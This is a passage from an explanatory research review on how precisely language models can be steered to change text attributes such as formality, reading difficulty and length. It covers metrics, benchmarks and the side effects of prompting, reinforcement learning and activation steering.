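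| Too difficult, same formality | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the source | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For the first output, r = (0.5, 0) and d = (0.4, 0.3). The output moved 0.4 in the requested direction instead of 0.5, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. Its total movement was √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 and its sideways movement was 0.3, so its orthogonality is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60.

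The last row shows why orthogonality needs miscalibration beside it. A model that copies the source has no side effects because it has done nothing. (Its orthogonality is strictly 0/0, which Chang and colleagues count as zero.)

Orthogonality can also be high when no unrequested attribute has changed. If a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and the model adds 0.5 difficulty and no formality, the orthogonality is 0.8. The model changed only attributes the user mentioned, but in the wrong proportions. To isolate side effects, an experimenter also needs to report the change in each attribute that should have stayed the same.

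### A test with 2,048 rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to rewriting. They chose four attributes that a formula can calculate, so that a judge's mistakes wouldn't count as failures of the model:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word.
- Formality is a score based on parts of speech. Nouns and adjectives raise it, while pronouns, verbs and interjections lower it.
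- Lexical diversity measures how long a text goes on before its words become repetitive.
- Length is the number of words.

The scale for each attribute covers the middle 95% of values in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel excerpts and plot summaries. A step of 0.1 is about one school grade of difficulty or 143 words of length. The steering error adds these different quantities together, so a different scaling could change which model scores best.

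The test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and kept the fourth fixed. Chang and colleagues sampled sources and goals evenly across the space, so that "more formal but shorter" counted as much as the more common "more formal and longer". The prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Since these words don't specify exact amounts, the scoring rounded requests and outputs to the same ranges.

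Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen levels. GPT-4.1 had the lowest single-attempt error, 0.429. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest orthogonality, with a median of 0.718, so at least half of its rewrites moved 46° or more away from the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. Because most goals changed three attributes, part of the 0.718 probably comes from changing them in the wrong proportions rather than from side effects.

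Increasing model size mainly brought the amount of change closer to what was requested. Llama 3.1's median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion, but orthogonality fell only slightly.

The other models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3-mini, other versions of Llama 3, two Llama models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen3. None is newer than spring 2025, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The 2026 studies by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and by Labroo and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show this either.

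### Prompting, repeated attempts and training

Chang and colleagues first tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B with better prompts. In their standard prompt, they told the model not to change anything beyond the requested edit, even if the result sounded awkward. Dropping this warning and adding specific editing instructions reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning may have also limited the changes the model was supposed to make. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

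Best-of-N sampling generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four rewrites, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, better than any model with a single rewrite. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. But each doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031, and the method requires a numerical target to compare the rewrites with.

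They then trained the same model with reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. Each request changed one of the two. The table shows means over 1,024 requests. These means are not comparable with the medians from the four-attribute test.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
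| Rewarded for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error greatly improved the amount of change but didn't reduce orthogonality. But the untrained model's low orthogonality is misleading because that model copied the source in 13.2% of cases, while the trained model never did. The two partial rewards each improved one measure and worsened the other.

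Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 when both were to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they were to move in opposite directions. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317. They take the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because results on the easier, same-direction requests got worse, so it is weak evidence of more independent control, even allowing for the earlier copying.

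Making a text less formal can also raise its measured reading difficulty. In one rewrite of a news story, the trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added many filler words. The formality score fell by 17.3 points, as requested. But the fillers lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which added 0.39 · 10 = 3.9 grades of reading difficulty. Shorter words reduced the difficulty by 1.2 grades, for a net increase of 2.7 according to the formula. Most readers would probably not find the text harder, which is a reason to check formula-based results with people.

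### Which levels a model can reach

A model may miss a target because it misinterpreted the request or because no request would have produced that output. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies the second possibility using two ideas from control theory. The reachable set contains every level of an attribute that some request can produce from a given starting text. The controllable set contains the levels reachable from nearly every starting text. For example, a model might be able to write very informally after "Hey!" but not after "Dear Sir or Madam". Very informal text would then be reachable from the first starting text but not controllable.

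Sampling can estimate these sets without looking inside the model. Suppose the scale has N = 10 bins, and a bin counts as reachable if at least p = 5% of random requests lead to it. The chance that m requests all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the reachable bins is at most N · (1 − p)^m. To keep this below 5%, m has to be at least

ln(0.05/10) / ln(0.95) = 103.3,

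or 104 requests for each starting text. Covering many starting texts takes more, because the chances of error add up.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues started with conversation openings written by another model, then asked for a story with a formality between 0 and 1. A trained scorer measured the formality, and for up to five turns the user told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. A level counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of the openings.

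Without examples in the prompt, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B all failed to cover the whole formality scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. For the two successful models, examples helped more than feedback, which often made them overshoot. The openings were unrelated to formality, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the earlier conversation conflicts with the request.

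A generator could reach every level of formality while consistently missing the requested one, so Cheng and colleagues also measured the average distance between requested and actual formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B's median distance was 0.09. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed by about 0.25, not far below the 0.33 expected from random levels. Control also varied by attribute. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for a string of a given length.

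### From a general tone to an exact word

Requests can also differ in how specific they are. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests three levels of detail. A request at the first level might be for enthusiasm, at the second for celebratory emphasis, and at the third for the word "hooray". The benchmark has eight concepts at each level in each of three domains (sentiment, personality and language features), with 7,560 samples in total.

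GPT-4.1-mini gave each output three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the rest of the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. The next table shows the published results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

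| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of average activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

All three control methods did about equally well on broad attributes. For exact wording, prompting still worked as well as it did for broad attributes, but adding the difference between average activations was hardly better than doing nothing. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A good score on a broad attribute therefore doesn't show that a method can produce a particular phrase.

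Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering usually expressed the concept more clearly, until fluency and instruction-following suffered. Comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength can therefore favour whichever is closer to its best setting.

### What steering costs elsewhere

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steering methods over their whole range of strengths. Its test suite, SteerScope, applies 15 measures to 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2. The measures cover how clearly the output expresses a requested concept and how steering affects fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals of harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness.

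Any method that changes internal activations and made the output express the concept more clearly than the main prompting method did also caused more side effects on average. Side effects generally grew with strength. The next table shows four methods on the smaller model, each at the strength with the best overall score. "Gain" is the increase in how clearly the output expresses the concept, and "loss" is the drop in how well the reply addresses the user's instruction, both on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

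| Method | Gain, English | Gain, other languages | Loss, English | Loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, gave the largest gain but also made replies much less relevant. For the last two methods, the gain was almost the same in other languages as in English, but relevance fell more than twice as much. An English-only test would have missed most of that drop. Side effects therefore need testing on the kinds of input that users will send, even if the main effect is known to carry over.

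Some side effects are improvements. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated measures, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. *SteeringSafety* (2025) counts harmful and beneficial changes separately, whereas a measure such as orthogonality treats them alike. Of 990 changes in behaviours that the steering didn't target, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total squared change, so they were larger on average as well as more common.

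### Attributes that go together in ordinary writing

Some attributes are linked in language, so changing one often changes another. In the human ratings for *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature* (2015), more formal sentences tended to be more informative, but formality was largely unrelated to how much a sentence implied. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, found that impoliteness and offensiveness often occur together in human writing. When they generated text with clashing styles, such as impoliteness and positive sentiment, the results were less appropriate. So it is unreasonable to expect a model to make a text much ruder without making it any more offensive.

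This objection partly applies to Chang and colleagues, who assumed that every goal was achievable. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.535 when asked to move reading difficulty and formality in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when asked to move them in the same direction. Part of that gap may arise because moving them in opposite directions is harder for anyone.

But the two attributes can be separated. In one example, the user wanted a Reddit post to be more formal and easier to read. The untrained model used longer words and kept the sentences long, which raised the difficulty by about 7 grades. The trained model also used longer words, which added 3.5 grades (11.8 · 0.3), but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words, which removed 3.9 grades. Labroo and colleagues add that users may want to set two attributes separately even if a model's internal representations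 tie them together. The test therefore depends on whether people can tell the attributes apart.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give stronger evidence that steering itself creates links between behaviours. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect. A single pattern, roughly how elaborate or terse the replies were, explained about 64% of the variation under steering but only 8.6–10% in unsteered text. Noise may explain part of this difference, because averaging over many steered outputs makes a shared pattern easier to see.

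Some side effects change sign depending on which attribute is steered. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of attributes with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Correlation in ordinary text can't explain these cases alone, because it has the same sign whichever attribute comes first.

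An experimenter can correct for natural links between attributes by estimating them from human writing. Suppose that in comparable human texts, formality rises by 0.4 for each 1.0 increase in reading difficulty. In the first output of the worked example, difficulty rose by 0.4, so we would expect formality to rise by 0.16. It rose by 0.30, leaving 0.14 that the link doesn't explain. This correction is rough because differences between texts by different people may not match the changes one person makes when revising a text.

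A better comparison is to have skilled editors carry out the same requests and measure the side effects of their edits in the same way. If they can make a text harder to read while barely changing its formality, the model's larger change in formality is a failure of control. If they can't, the goal may be unrealistic. An easier check is to sample repeatedly from the model. One good rewrite among 128 samples shows that a text can be made harder to read without much change in formality, but finding none doesn't rule it out.

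A user who asks only for "more formal" text may welcome somewhat longer words, but one who adds "keep it easy to read" will not. Running both requests on the same texts shows whether the model can keep readability constant when asked.
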